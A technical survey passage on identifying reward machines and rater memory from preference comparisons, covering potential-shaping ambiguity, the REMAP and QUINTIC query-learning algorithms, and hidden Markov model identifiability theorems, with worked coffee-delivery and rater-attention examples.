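According to Eisner, the minimal machine is unique except for how weights are distributed along its paths. Hanneforth and colleagues state that two minimal deterministic machines compute the same totals if and only if pushing turns one into the other. *Minimizing subsequential transducers* (Choffrut, 2001) surveys the corresponding theory for deterministic machines that output strings instead of numbers. Every function that such a machine can compute also has a minimal machine.

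Comparisons determine totals only up to a constant, so these theorems need a small extension. Suppose that the memory state determines which labels can come next and whether the episode can stop, and that every state lies on some finished episode. Let M and N be minimal machines whose undiscounted totals differ by a constant C on all finished episodes.

1. Two histories that lead to the same state of either machine pass the merging test. Each machine is minimal, so it has one state per class of histories, and we can match the states of M and N by class, as with ordinary merging. After this renaming, their updates agree.
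2. Let D(u,σ) be the reward in N minus the reward in M. For any history that leads to u, add up D along the history and call the sum φ(u).
3. This sum doesn't depend on the chosen history. Any continuation that finishes the episode from u brings the sum to C, and the continuation's own contribution depends only on u and its labels.
4. One more label σ changes the sum by D(u,σ), so D(u,σ) = φ(δ(u,σ)) − φ(u). In every ending state, φ equals C.

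The two machines therefore differ only by a renaming and a potential that has the same value in every ending state. If the noise level β is unknown, a positive scale factor also remains undetermined.

Whether the minimal machine is unique depends on the kind of weights. Eisner gives an example in which the machine multiplies weights along a path, and each weight has the form m + n√−5, where m and n are integers. Among these numbers, 6 factors as both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). One state can merge with either of two neighbours, depending on which factor the pushing step removes, but the three cannot all merge, so there are two different minimal machines. Real-valued rewards avoid this problem because any reward can be subtracted from any other.

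### Episodes of one fixed length

If every episode has exactly T labels, the merging test applies only to histories of the same length. A history x of length 3 needs T − 3 more labels and a history y of length 5 needs T − 5, so no continuation z completes both, and there are no totals G(xz) and G(yz) to compare. The data therefore support a machine with a separate set of memory states for each step.

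With T = 2, the coffee task has nine episodes, and only co has a nonzero total. After one label, the histories o and n merge, while c needs its own state. After two labels, all nine histories merge because nothing can follow them. Including the start, this gives four memory states, while the original machine has two. To recover the original machine, the observer has to assume that being empty-handed at the start and being empty-handed one step later are the same memory state. This is a plausible assumption about the rater, but no comparison of two-label episodes can test it.

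The assumption also leaves less freedom in the rewards. A memory that includes a clock allows a different potential at each step. For example, the rater could give 0.4 for any pickup before the last step and 0.6 for a delivery, and subtract 0.4 if the agent enters the last step with a coffee and doesn't deliver it. Every total stays the same. A machine without a clock can't represent this rule. If episodes can end in either of its two memory states, φ must have the same value in both, so a potential can't change the original rewards.

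Even without a clock, comparisons between episodes of equal length can't detect a constant k added to every step reward. A potential on the coffee machine's memory states can't produce this change, because without discounting it never alters the reward of a step that leaves the memory unchanged. On a machine with a clock, a potential equal to k times the number of steps taken produces the same change.

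With episodes of T + 1 labels as well, histories whose lengths differ by one share some continuations, so the totals can at least rule out a proposed merger. Comparisons between episodes of different lengths also determine k. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of minimum and maximum trajectory lengths as an open problem.

### Pairs of environment state and memory state

The derivations so far treat the memory as the only limit on which label sequences can occur. In practice the environment also imposes limits. Skalse and colleagues solve the corresponding problem for ordinary rewards R(s,a,s′), which depend on the environment's state s, the agent's action a and the next state s′. Their trajectories are infinite and discounted, and a finished episode stays in a terminal state that pays 0. A potential Φ now attaches a number to each environment state, with 0 at terminal states.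 Apart from rewards on transitions that never occur, they prove the following:

- The exact totals of all trajectories from the start determine R up to a potential that is 0 in every initial state.
- Logistic comparisons of these trajectories determine R up to a potential with the same value in every initial state.
- Logistic comparisons of trajectory fragments, including single transitions and the empty fragment, determine R exactly.

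The second result allows slightly more freedom than the first because comparisons don't determine the additive constant. The third fits the case where a rater can compare a sequence with its own extension.

Their proof that nothing else remains free resembles step 3 above. Suppose two reward functions give totals that differ by a constant k, and some path of n steps leads to the state s. Let d be the difference accumulated along that path. From s onward, the two totals differ by (k − d)/γ^n. This number doesn't depend on what happens after s, so it is a property of s and serves as the potential.

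To apply these theorems to a reward machine, we treat each pair (s,u) of environment state s and memory state u as one state. A transition that produces the label σ then leads to (s′, δ(u,σ)) and gives reward r(u,σ). If we know the memory updates δ, the comparisons determine this reward up to a potential Φ(s,u).

When δ is unknown, we can run two candidate machines M and N side by side and use triples (s,u,v), where u is the memory state of M and v that of N. The rewards of both machines are then ordinary rewards on the same finite set of states. By the second theorem, no comparison of complete trajectories distinguishes M from N if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

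r_N(v,σ) − r_M(u,σ) = γΦ(s′,u′,v′) − Φ(s,u,v)

for every transition that can occur, with one shared value at all initial triples and 0 at terminal ones. This is a finite system of linear equations. For an environment with 100 states and machines with two and four memory states, it has at most 800 unknown potentials, so a computer can easily check whether a solution exists.

The potential can depend on the environment as well as the memory. Suppose an agent walks up and down a corridor, with one label for a step east and another for a step west, and every episode starts and ends at the same door. Each episode has as many steps east as west, so without discounting, adding 1 to the reward for east and subtracting 1 from the reward for west leaves every total unchanged. A machine with one memory state can represent both sets of rewards, but they differ by a potential on the agent's position in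 the corridor, not on the memory state. So when the environment restricts the label sequences more than the memory does, comparing totals may not determine the machine up to renaming its memory states and adding a potential on them.

### When the choice of potential matters

If the agent will act in the same kind of episodes as those the rater compared, the choice of potential is harmless. For ordinary rewards, Skalse and colleagues show that a potential lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The same holds for pairs of environment state and memory state. An agent carrying a coffee gets 0.6 instead of 1 for delivering it, but the value of every other action available to it also falls by 0.4. The ranking of imperfect policies doesn't change either, because the expected totals of all policies shift by the same constant.

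Losing memory states through the merging test is also harmless. If G(xz) − G(yz) is the same for every z, the same continuation is best after x and after y, so the agent doesn't need to tell the two histories apart.

The choice of potential can matter a great deal when the rule for ending episodes changes. Suppose a learner sees only episodes that end with the agent empty-handed and settles on the version with φ(carrying) = 1.5, which fits every comparison perfectly. The agent then works under a time limit that allows only one round and lets it stop while carrying a coffee. Under the learned rewards, picking up the coffee and keeping it earns 1.5, while delivering it earns 1, so the agent keeps it. The true rewards are 0 for keeping the coffee and 1 for delivering it.

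Changing the discount factor can cause similar problems. With γ = 0.9 and φ(carrying) = 10, the learned machine gives a reward of 9 for a pickup, −9 for a delivery, and −1 for each step holding the coffee in between. If the agent then plans without discounting, even the fastest delivery earns a total of 0 and any delay makes the total negative, so fetching coffee is never worthwhile. Changes in the environment's dynamics cause further transfer problems.

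The potential also matters to anyone who wants to know what the rater values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between learning a reward to imitate a demonstrator's behaviour and learning one to understand the demonstrator's real intentions. The reward has to match those intentions only in the second case. In the coffee example, the finished episodes provide no evidence about whether the rater cares about pickups.

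A few comparisons of unfinished trajectories can settle this. A rater prefers c to the empty sequence with probability 0.599 if a pickup earns 0.4, and with probability 0.5 if it earns nothing. In general, once the minimal machine is known up to a potential, one well-measured comparison per non-ending memory state is enough. Each comparison is between an unfinished history that leads to that state and a finished episode, and the difference in their totals determines the state's potential.

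This works only if the rater judges an unfinished trajectory by the reward it has already earned. A rater who expects the agent to deliver the coffee might value c at 1, the same as the finished delivery co, and so prefer c to the empty sequence with probability 0.731. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the whole reward comes at pickup. This is a realistic concern because Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's preferences better than summed reward does.

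## Learning the machine from noiseless preference queries

A noiseless rater says whether one sequence is better than, worse than or equal to another, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Because it makes none of a logistic rater's mistakes, its comparisons reveal only how the two total rewards are ordered, not how far apart they are.

In a task with a single label, a, one machine has a single memory state and gives a reward of 1 at every step. Another has two memory states and gives rewards of 1 and 2 in turn.

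| Number of steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, constant machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total, alternating machine | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Both machines rank longer sequences higher, so a noiseless rater gives the same answers under either, and no number of questions can reveal the second memory state. Discounting doesn't change these answers, because each extra step still adds a positive amount. With a logistic rater, one pair is enough to tell the machines apart, because the rater prefers aa to a with probability 0.731 under the constant machine and 0.881 under the alternating one.

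The missing information can change which decision is best. Suppose an agent can either take exactly two steps or gamble on an equal chance of one step or three. Under the constant machine, both options are worth 2. Under the alternating machine, the safe option is worth 3 and the gamble 2.5. If the rewards alternate starting with 2 instead of 1, the safe option is still worth 3 but the gamble is worth 3.5. All three machines rank every sequence identically, but whether the gamble is better depends on which machine is the true one. In an environment without chance, the ranking would be enough to find the best plan.

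### Angluin's L*

Two algorithms learn machines from noiseless preferences, and both build on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton that accepts or rejects sequences. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, describes the two kinds of query that L* makes to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the proposal classifies wrongly. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies both kinds along with subset, superset, disjointness and exhaustiveness queries.

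Without a limit on the number of states, membership queries alone cannot identify the automaton. Equivalence queries alone would eventually succeed, since the learner could propose every automaton in turn, but this is far too slow. L* uses both kinds of query and records the answers to membership queries in a table. Each row is labeled by a history, each column is labeled by a continuation, and each entry is the teacher's answer for the history followed by the continuation. Two histories with different rows need different states, because any column where the rows differ is a distinguishing continuation.

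L* extends the table until it has two properties:

- The table is closed if adding any label to a listed history gives a row that some listed history already has. If not, L* lists the extended history too.
- The table is consistent if any two listed histories with the same row still have equal rows after the same label. If not, L* adds a column that separates them.

The distinct rows then become the states of a proposed automaton. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes as rows and continues.

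### REMAP

Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm, REMAP, replaces the membership queries with preference queries. A function f assigns each sequence an output from a known, finite, ordered set, and the teacher prefers w to w′ if f(w) > f(w′). The state in which a sequence ends determines its output, so the teacher does not add up rewards. For a reward machine, f(w) is the reward for the last step of w.

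This differs from the usual model of a rater. In the coffee example, REMAP's teacher prefers co to con because con ends with an idle step, although both total 1. It rates co and coco as equal, although their totals are 1 and 2. Ranking by the final state makes more sense when the outputs are classes of outcome, as in the paper's example of safe, risky, dangerous and fatal.

REMAP uses a Moore machine, which attaches outputs to states instead of transitions, so the coffee machine needs a third state, "just delivered", with output 1. Without the label n, a run can go as follows.

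1. The table starts with the empty history ε and the empty continuation. It needs outputs for ε, c and o. REMAP doesn't know them, so it enters an unknown for each, which makes this a symbolic observation table, and asks the teacher to compare the sequences. All three are equal.
2. REMAP replaces equal unknowns with a single one, x. This step is called unification. Every row is now the same, so the table is closed and consistent and has one state.
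3. A constraint solver chooses an output for x that fits all the answers. Suppose it chooses 0. REMAP then proposes a machine that always outputs 0.
4. The teacher returns the counterexample co, along with its correct output, 1. REMAP lists c and co as histories and asks for more comparisons. The teacher prefers co to ε, so co gets a second unknown, y, with y > x and y = 1.
5. The histories ε and c have the same row, but adding o gives o and co, whose outputs differ. The table is inconsistent, so REMAP adds o as a continuation.

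| History | Output now | Output after o |
|---|---|---|
| ε | x | x |
| c | x | y |
| co | y | x |
| o | x | x |
| cc | x | y |
| coc | x | y |
| coo | x | x |

The first three rows are distinct and become the states. The other four give the remaining transitions. For example, coc has the same row as c, so picking up a coffee after a delivery leads back to "carrying". The only output below 1 is 0, so the solver sets x = 0, and the teacher accepts the machine. Moving the outputs back to the transitions lets "just delivered" merge with "empty-handed", because each label takes both to the same state. The result is the original reward machine, which has two memory states.

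### REMAP's guarantees and tests

Hsiung and colleagues prove that each counterexample either reveals the value of another output or forces REMAP to add a state. A target with n states and |Σ^O| possible outputs therefore needs at most n + |Σ^O| − 1 equivalence queries. The limit for the coffee machine is four, and the run above used two. REMAP always ends with the minimal machine, up to renaming.

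REMAP makes O(mn² ln(mn²)) preference queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. The table holds on the order of mn² different sequences, and sorting N sequences takes on the order of N ln N comparisons. This bound treats the number of labels as fixed. If a label is a set of events, k events give 2^k labels, and REMAP has to try each of them after every listed history.

Real teachers can't check a proposed machine on infinitely many sequences, so in a second version of REMAP, the teacher tests each proposal on random sequences. The guarantee is then "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with probability at least 1 − d, the final machine gives the wrong output on at most a fraction ε of sequences drawn from the same distribution. The k-th equivalence query needs at least (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)/ε samples. For a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, this is 369 sequences for the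 first query and 993 for the tenth.

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that the machine has all the right memory states. In the paper's test sets, most sequences have random lengths averaging five labels. Only about one random sequence in 800 is longer than 30 labels, so random sampling would rarely detect a memory state that matters only after 30 steps.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four tasks from OfficeWorld, the gridworld used in the coffee example, and ten from CraftWorld, a two-dimensional gridworld version of Minecraft. The exact version always recovered the correct machine. They ran the PAC version 100 times per task. As the teacher checked more samples per equivalence query, the share of correct machines approached 1 on every task, and the reward the agent lost by using the learned machine approached 0.

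The exact version of REMAP used about 0.21 N ln N comparisons for N sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, that is roughly 1,460 comparisons, not many more than the 1,000 membership queries L* would have used. But a program with access to the true machine answered all of REMAP's queries, so the tests don't show how it would perform with people answering.

### Inferring step rewards from rankings of totals

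REMAP's unification fails when the teacher ranks total rewards, because the table must record which step rewards are equal and the teacher compares only totals. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) addresses this with an algorithm called QUINTIC. It handles sums, discounted sums, products and REMAP's final-state outputs, provided the learner knows which of these the teacher uses.

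Suppose label σ earns ρ after history w, and label σ′ earns ρ′ after history w′. For undiscounted sums,

ρ − ρ′ = [G(wσ) − G(w′σ′)] − [G(w) − G(w′)].

The teacher's answers give the sign of each bracket. If the first is positive and the second is zero or negative, ρ is larger. If both are zero, ρ and ρ′ are equal. If both are positive or both are negative, the answer depends on their sizes, which the teacher doesn't reveal. QUINTIC can then group the same four totals differently:

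ρ − ρ′ = [G(wσ) − G(w)] − [G(w′σ′) − G(w′)].

These brackets are the step rewards, so this grouping settles the comparison if their signs differ or both are zero. If neither grouping settles it, the comparison stays open. The coffee machine has an example of each outcome.

| Step rewards compared | Answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| o after c, and o at the start | co is better than o; c equals ε | The first is larger |
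| o after c, and o after cc | co equals cco; c equals cc | They are equal |
| o after c, and o after coc | co is worse than coco; c is worse than coc; both steps earn more than 0 | Open |

The rule can treat two nonzero step rewards as equal only if the histories before them have the same total reward. The first and second deliveries in coco don't meet this condition. More comparisons wouldn't help, because a rater who gives rewards of 1 and 2 for alternate deliveries ranks every sequence by its number of deliveries, just as the original rater does.

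With discounting, the first grouping works only for histories of equal length, because otherwise the two step rewards have different weights. We can therefore declare step rewards at different times equal only if both are zero. Taking logarithms turns a product of positive numbers into a sum, so the undiscounted rule applies to such products.

### QUINTIC's search

When the rule leaves a comparison open, QUINTIC must guess. It uses a solver to find values that satisfy all the answers and make as many open pairs equal as possible, because more equalities usually mean fewer states. It then unifies the table and extends it until it is closed and consistent. Extending the table adds unknowns, which may require more guesses. If a chain of guesses fails, QUINTIC goes back and tries another.

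A wrong chain could go on forever, so QUINTIC first tries all chains up to a short length and raises the limit only when they all fail (iterative deepening). A failed set of guesses may become possible again in a larger table, so QUINTIC rules it out only for tables of the current size or smaller. Hsiung and colleagues prove that this search covers all possible machines and ends with a minimal one.

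QUINTIC learned all 25 target machines in tests with 100 runs per target for each variant. Discounted sums and products were the hardest. Some of the discounted problems had more than 1,000 open comparisons, although QUINTIC typically needed at most 50 rounds of guesses. Without iterative deepening, it still learned every target under sums and discounted sums, but it never finished for some products. When it was prevented from adding counterexamples to the table, it ran out of memory on some targets.

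### The numbers come from the equivalence queries

QUINTIC can learn the alternating machine even though preferences can't distinguish it from the constant one. It can do this because equivalence queries also give it information about reward totals. If QUINTIC proposes the constant machine, a teacher giving strong feedback can return aa with its true total, 3. With weak feedback, the teacher says only that the total of aa is not 2. A teacher who knew only the ranking could give neither kind of feedback.

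The REMAP paper also defines a purely ordinal test, in which a proposal only has to rank all sequences as the teacher does. The constant machine would pass this test even if the true machine were the alternating one. Both algorithms instead require the proposal to match the teacher's values exactly, so their guarantees don't show that preferences alone identify the machine.

Strong feedback also requires raters to state a sequence's total reward, which preference learning usually tries to avoid. If a rater can do this for any sequence, the step rewards follow by subtraction, and comparisons are unnecessary. The exact version of REMAP needs only a few such totals, at most one per counterexample, but the sampling version needs someone to check the machine's predicted value for hundreds of sequences.

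### What preferences alone identify

Preferences that rank final states are enough to identify the memory. An answer of "equal" means two sequences have the same output, so the comparisons show whether any continuation distinguishes two histories. Hsiung and colleagues prove that all the machines REMAP could propose from the same finished table have the same states and transitions and differ only in their output values. If the number of states has a known limit, a finite set of preferences therefore identifies the minimal machine up to renaming states and changing the outputs without changing their order. If the machine uses every output in a known set, their order also determines their values.

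*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) learns such machines without equivalence queries. Its teacher may also call two sequences incomparable. In the main example, a robot bee pollinates flowers, and its supervisor most prefers that it pollinate tulips first and then another kind. The supervisor can't rank pollinating only tulips against pollinating daisies or orchids first and then another kind.

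Their algorithm starts with a separate state for every prefix in the data and merges states unless this would give two differently ranked sequences the same final state. They prove that it finds the minimal machine if the data contain enough comparisons, which must cover every transition and include a continuation that distinguishes different states wherever the algorithm might otherwise merge them. When each sequence was compared with half of the others, the algorithm found the correct machine in 9 of 10 trials with 200 sequences, and in all 10 with 400. Even 200 sequences require at least 10,000 comparisons. Users can't check whether they have enough data, because the condition depends on the unknown machine. For arbitrary data, deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

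Rankings of total rewards identify less about the machine than the totals themselves do. The trick with alternate deliveries works for any machine with whole-number rewards, and for rational rewards after rescaling. If φ is a strictly increasing function on the whole numbers whose steps repeat with some period p, such as 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, then replacing every total G(w) with φ(G(w)) − φ(0) preserves the ranking. The reward for a step from total g to g + r becomes φ(g + r) − φ(g). This depends only on r and the remainder of g after division by p, so a finite machine can produce it by remembering that remainder along with the original memory state.

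Choosing the smallest machine that fits the ranking removes many of these alternatives. For the coffee machine, it leaves only renaming and a positive scale factor:

1. The empty sequence ties with c, o and n, so all three labels earn 0 in the start state.
2. It also ties with cc and cn but loses to co. So c leads to a second state, where c and n earn 0 and o earns some x > 0.
3. Whether one more o adds reward shows which of the two states a history leads to. It adds reward after c, cc and cn, but not after o, n or co. This determines all the transitions.

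In other tasks, the preferences don't determine the rewards of even the smallest machine that fits them. Suppose b always earns 1, and a earns a bonus the first time it occurs and nothing afterwards. Bonuses of 0.3 and 0.7 give the same ranking, because both are greater than 0 and less than the reward for one b. Both machines have two memory states, and no smaller machine fits, because a one-state machine would give a the same reward every time.

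Some features of the machine are still identifiable. Comparing wσ with w reveals whether the reward for σ after w is positive, negative or zero. If two histories have the same continuation but the reward for one of its steps differs in sign, the histories need different memory states. The coffee memory is identifiable for this reason. Other labels can reveal more. If the single-label task gains a label b that always earns 1 and doesn't affect the memory, aa ties with bb under the constant machine but with bbb under the alternating one.

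Memory also makes it harder to rank individual step rewards. For rewards without memory, Skalse and colleagues define a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, which can change the sizes of rewards but keeps their order and leaves zero at zero. If a rater can compare single transitions with each other and with the empty fragment, those comparisons determine the reward at least up to such a transformation. In a reward machine, the rater can't compare a step taken while carrying a coffee without also judging the history that led to it, so even the order of two step rewards may remain unknown.

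### When the teacher makes mistakes

REMAP and QUINTIC both assume the teacher's answers are consistent, and a single mistake can break this assumption. Suppose the teacher in the coffee run above wrongly calls co and o equal. REMAP then gives both the same unknown, which must equal 1 because the teacher has already given 1 as the output of co. The new table has only one distinct row, so REMAP proposes a machine that always outputs 1. The teacher can reject it by returning o with an output of 0. The unknown must now be both 0 and 1, so the solver finds no solution.

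Asking each question several times helps if mistakes are independent. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, the majority of five answers is wrong only 0.9% of the time. Across the 1,460 comparisons for a table of 1,000 sequences, that still means about 12 wrong majorities on average. With a logistic rater, the learner can also use the repeated answers to recover step rewards without guessing. But no finite number of repetitions can prove that two totals are exactly equal, which unification relies on.

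Systematic mistakes are harder to correct. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) tests the PAC version of L\* on automata with added noise, such as randomly inverted answers or altered input labels. The algorithm handles random noise well but structured noise poorly. These experiments use membership queries, so they are only indirect evidence about preference queries.

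Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work, and related work from 2025 and 2026 addresses different problems. *RLAF* (2025) does the reverse, using a known automaton to rank trajectories and then learning a reward from the rankings. Parac and colleagues learn reward machines from noisy data, but the noise is in label detection, not in a rater's answers. They build on a logic-based learner that weights each example, which makes it easier to adapt to noise.

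A similar approach might work for preferences, penalizing each answer that the machine contradicts instead of requiring the machine to fit them all. The learner would then have to weigh contradicted answers against extra memory states. If a memory state affects only a few comparisons, the learner could mistake its effects for the rater's errors and leave it out.

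## What hidden Markov model theory can identify

A reward machine has deterministic memory, which may not match a person's. For example, a rater's attention can lapse at any moment, whatever the agent does. Since the 1950s, statisticians have used hidden Markov models to study hidden states that change at random. Their theorems assume that the observer sees a signal from the hidden state at every step, which comparisons between whole trajectories may not provide.

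A hidden Markov model has n memory states and a set of possible signals. Three sets of probabilities define it:

- π_i is the probability that the memory starts in state i;
- A_ij is the probability that it moves from state i to state j;
- B_iy is the probability that it emits signal y while in state i.

At each step the memory emits a signal and then moves, and both depend only on the current state. To find the probability of a signal sequence, we add up the probabilities of all the paths the memory could have taken while emitting it.

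Suppose a rater is either attentive or distracted, and at each step either reacts to the agent (signal 1) or doesn't (signal 0). An attentive rater reacts with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.4. The rater stays in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.8. Both states are equally likely at the start. The observer sees only a string of ones and zeros and wants to recover 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8.

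Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, asked when this is possible. In their main example, the memory has four states, and the signal shows only whether the current state is among the first two or the last two. Apart from some degenerate cases, the probabilities of eight short signal sequences determine the probability of every other sequence. But the transition matrix has twelve free entries, three in each row, so even unlimited data typically leave at least four of them undetermined.

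*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) recounts a more encouraging result that Petrie proved in 1969. Models in which each state can have its own signal probabilities are generically identifiable up to renaming the states, which means that the signals determine the model for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. Blackwell and Koopmans's models belong to that exceptional set because pairs of their states emit exactly the same signals.

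### Recovering a memory from three signals

Three consecutive signals are enough to recover the rater's memory. Once we know the memory state at the middle step, the signals before, during and after that step are independent. The probability of seeing y1, y2 and y3 is therefore

P(y1, y2, y3) = Σ_i p_i a_i(y1) b_i(y2) c_i(y3).

Here p_i is the probability that the middle state is i, and a_i, b_i and c_i are the probabilities of the earlier, middle and later signals given that state. In the example, unlimited data give these values:

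| First signal | Third signal | Probability with middle signal 1 | Probability with any middle signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.338 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.205 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.122 | 0.205 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.145 |

Each of the last two columns is a two-by-two table that is the sum of an attentive part and a distracted part, one for each memory state. Requiring a middle signal of 1 multiplies the attentive part by 0.9 and the distracted part by 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 times the last column from the one before it cancels the distracted part. The remaining table comes from the attentive state alone, so its rows are proportional.

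The observer doesn't know the number 0.4, but can search for any λ that makes the rows proportional:

(0.338 − 0.445λ)(0.068 − 0.145λ) = (0.122 − 0.205λ)².

This simplifies to λ² − 1.3λ + 0.36 = 0, and the solutions are 0.9 and 0.4, the two reaction probabilities.

The tables that remain give the transition probabilities. Subtracting 0.4 times the last column leaves 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. In each row the first entry is four times the second, so the next signal after the 0.9 state is 1 with probability 0.8. If the rater stays in that state with probability s, then 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.8, which gives s = 0.8. Subtracting 0.9 times the last column leaves four equal entries, so the next signal after the 0.4 state is 1 with probability 0.5. By the same calculation, the rater leaves that state with probability 0.2. This determines the whole model except for the names of its states.

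Pairs of signals would not be enough to determine the model's four unknowns, which are two reaction probabilities and two transition probabilities. The table of pair probabilities has only two free numbers, because its entries sum to 1 and the two mixed pairs are equally likely.

For larger models, the argument uses a theorem Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s about three-way arrays that are sums of n products, like the formula above. The probabilities a_i form the rows of one matrix, and b_i and c_i form the rows of two others. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k for which every set of k rows is linearly independent. If the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2n + 2, the array determines all three matrices and the weights p_i, up to the order of the states. In the example, each rank is 2, so the sum is 6, exactly the minimum required.

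Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, turn this into a theorem about hidden Markov models whose memory starts in its long-run distribution. They make three assumptions:

- the observer knows the number of memory states;
- the transition matrix has full rank;
- the signal distributions of the states are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

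The distribution of three consecutive signals then determines the model up to renaming the states. The assumptions make the rows of each of the three matrices linearly independent, so each matrix has Kruskal rank n. With two or more states, 3n is at least 2n + 2, so Kruskal's theorem determines the matrices, and the middle one gives the signal distribution of each state. The distribution of the next signal after state i is a weighted sum of these distributions, with the transition probabilities A_ij as weights. The weights are unique because the distributions are linearly independent.

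### Why only the names remain free

*Generic Identification of Binary-Valued Hidden Markov Processes* (Schönhuth, 2011) shows that, outside an explicit exceptional set, exactly d! hidden Markov models with d memory states produce the same signals, one for each way of naming the states. A minimal reward machine has only (d − 1)! namings because its start state is fixed. In a hidden Markov model, relabeling the states also relabels the starting probabilities, so all d names can be permuted.

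The count follows from a short calculation. Let T_y be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is B_iy A_ij, the probability of emitting y and moving to j. The probability of a sequence is then π T_y1 T_y2 … T_yT 1, where the final 1 is a column of ones. Schönhuth states that if no smaller matrices give the same probabilities, any other d-state model with these probabilities has the form

π′ = πS and T′_y = S⁻¹ T_y S,

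where S is an invertible matrix whose rows each sum to 1. Two further conditions force S to be a renaming: A is invertible, and some signal y has a different probability in each state.

1. Put the probabilities of signal y on the diagonal of a matrix D_y, so that T_y = D_y A.
2. Adding T′_y over all signals gives A′ = S⁻¹AS. Since A is invertible, dividing out A′ leaves D′_y = S⁻¹ D_y S.
3. Both D_y and D′_y are diagonal, and D_y has distinct entries. The equation D_y S = S D′_y then allows only one nonzero entry in each column of S.
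4. S is invertible, so each row also has exactly one nonzero entry. It equals 1 because the row sums to 1. S therefore only permutes the states.

These conditions hold for almost all parameter values, and the memory doesn't need to start in its long-run distribution.

### When the rank condition fails

If the rater in the example stays in the same state with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, both rows of the transition matrix become (0.5, 0.5), and its rank drops from 2 to 1. The rater's next state then doesn't depend on the current one, so the signals are independent, and each is 1 with probability (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65.

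A rater with reaction probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 produces exactly the same signals, as does a rater with a single memory state and a reaction probability of 0.65. Longer sequences don't help distinguish these raters, because they only add independent signals with the same probability. Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014) generalize this example in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*. For any number of states above one, they build models that have linearly independent signal distributions but are not identifiable, because two states have identical outgoing transition probabilities.

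The example also refutes a stronger claim. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013) describes a condition for identifiability as both necessary and sufficient. Each state has a row containing the products of every signal probability with every transition probability, and the condition is that these rows are linearly independent. With reaction probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 and fresh draws at each step, the rows are (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3). They are independent, but the model isn't identifiable. The proof shows that an array containing the next memory state has a unique decomposition, but the observer never sees the memory state. Zubia and Jansen discuss this criterion in an appendix, but their results don't depend on it.

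### What longer sequences can repair

Linearly dependent signal distributions are a less serious problem. Suppose the rater can also be half-attentive and then reacts with probability 0.65, the average of 0.9 and 0.4. A single signal from a half-attentive rater then has the same distribution as one from a rater who is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and the theorem of Gassiat and colleagues no longer applies. But the half-attentive state can still have different transition probabilities, which affect later signals.

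Alexandrovich and colleagues prove that such a model is identifiable if the signal distributions are merely distinct, provided that the transition matrix has full rank and the memory keeps returning to every state without a fixed period. If the memory starts in its long-run distribution, 2K + 1 consecutive signals are enough for K states, or seven signals for three states. If the start is arbitrary, their bound rises to (2K + 1)(K² − 2K + 2) + 1, or 36 signals for three states. Among models that meet these conditions, the signals also determine the number of states.

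For generic models, much shorter sequences can be enough. Allman and colleagues show that 2k + 1 consecutive signals suffice for r states and κ possible signals if the binomial coefficient C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) is at least r. With two possible signals, this means 2r − 1 signals, or 199 for a memory with 100 states. *Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (Sharan et al., 2017) lowers the requirement to 2⌈log_κ r⌉ + 1, or 15 for the same memory.

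However, a generic result may not cover the models that matter in practice, because models with impossible transitions form a set of measure zero among all transition matrices. In an extreme case, a rater has one of n temperaments and never changes. With two possible signals, only the number of ones in a sequence is then informative, and Sharan and colleagues note that the sequences must be about n signals long, rather than about log n. Memories made up of short cycles cause a similar problem. For a fixed pattern of possible transitions, Sharan and colleagues prove that almost all models are identifiable from 4⌈log_m n⌉ + 1 signals if the pattern lets the memory run through all its states in sufficiently long cycles.

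An identifiable model can also take too much data to learn. Sharan and colleagues study memories that move at random on a dense network, where each state has many possible successors but there are few possible signals. If the signal distributions are chosen at random, no method can learn the transitions, even approximately, from a number of samples polynomial in n.

### Different models with the same output

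Two hidden Markov models can produce the same signals even if they differ by more than the names of their states. Suppose we split the distracted state into "tired" and "daydreaming", and in both the rater reacts with probability 0.4 and becomes attentive with probability 0.2. We can divide the remaining 0.8 between the two new states in any proportion without changing the distribution of the signals. We can merge the two states, which is called lumping, because they have the same signal distribution and the same total probability of moving to each group of states.

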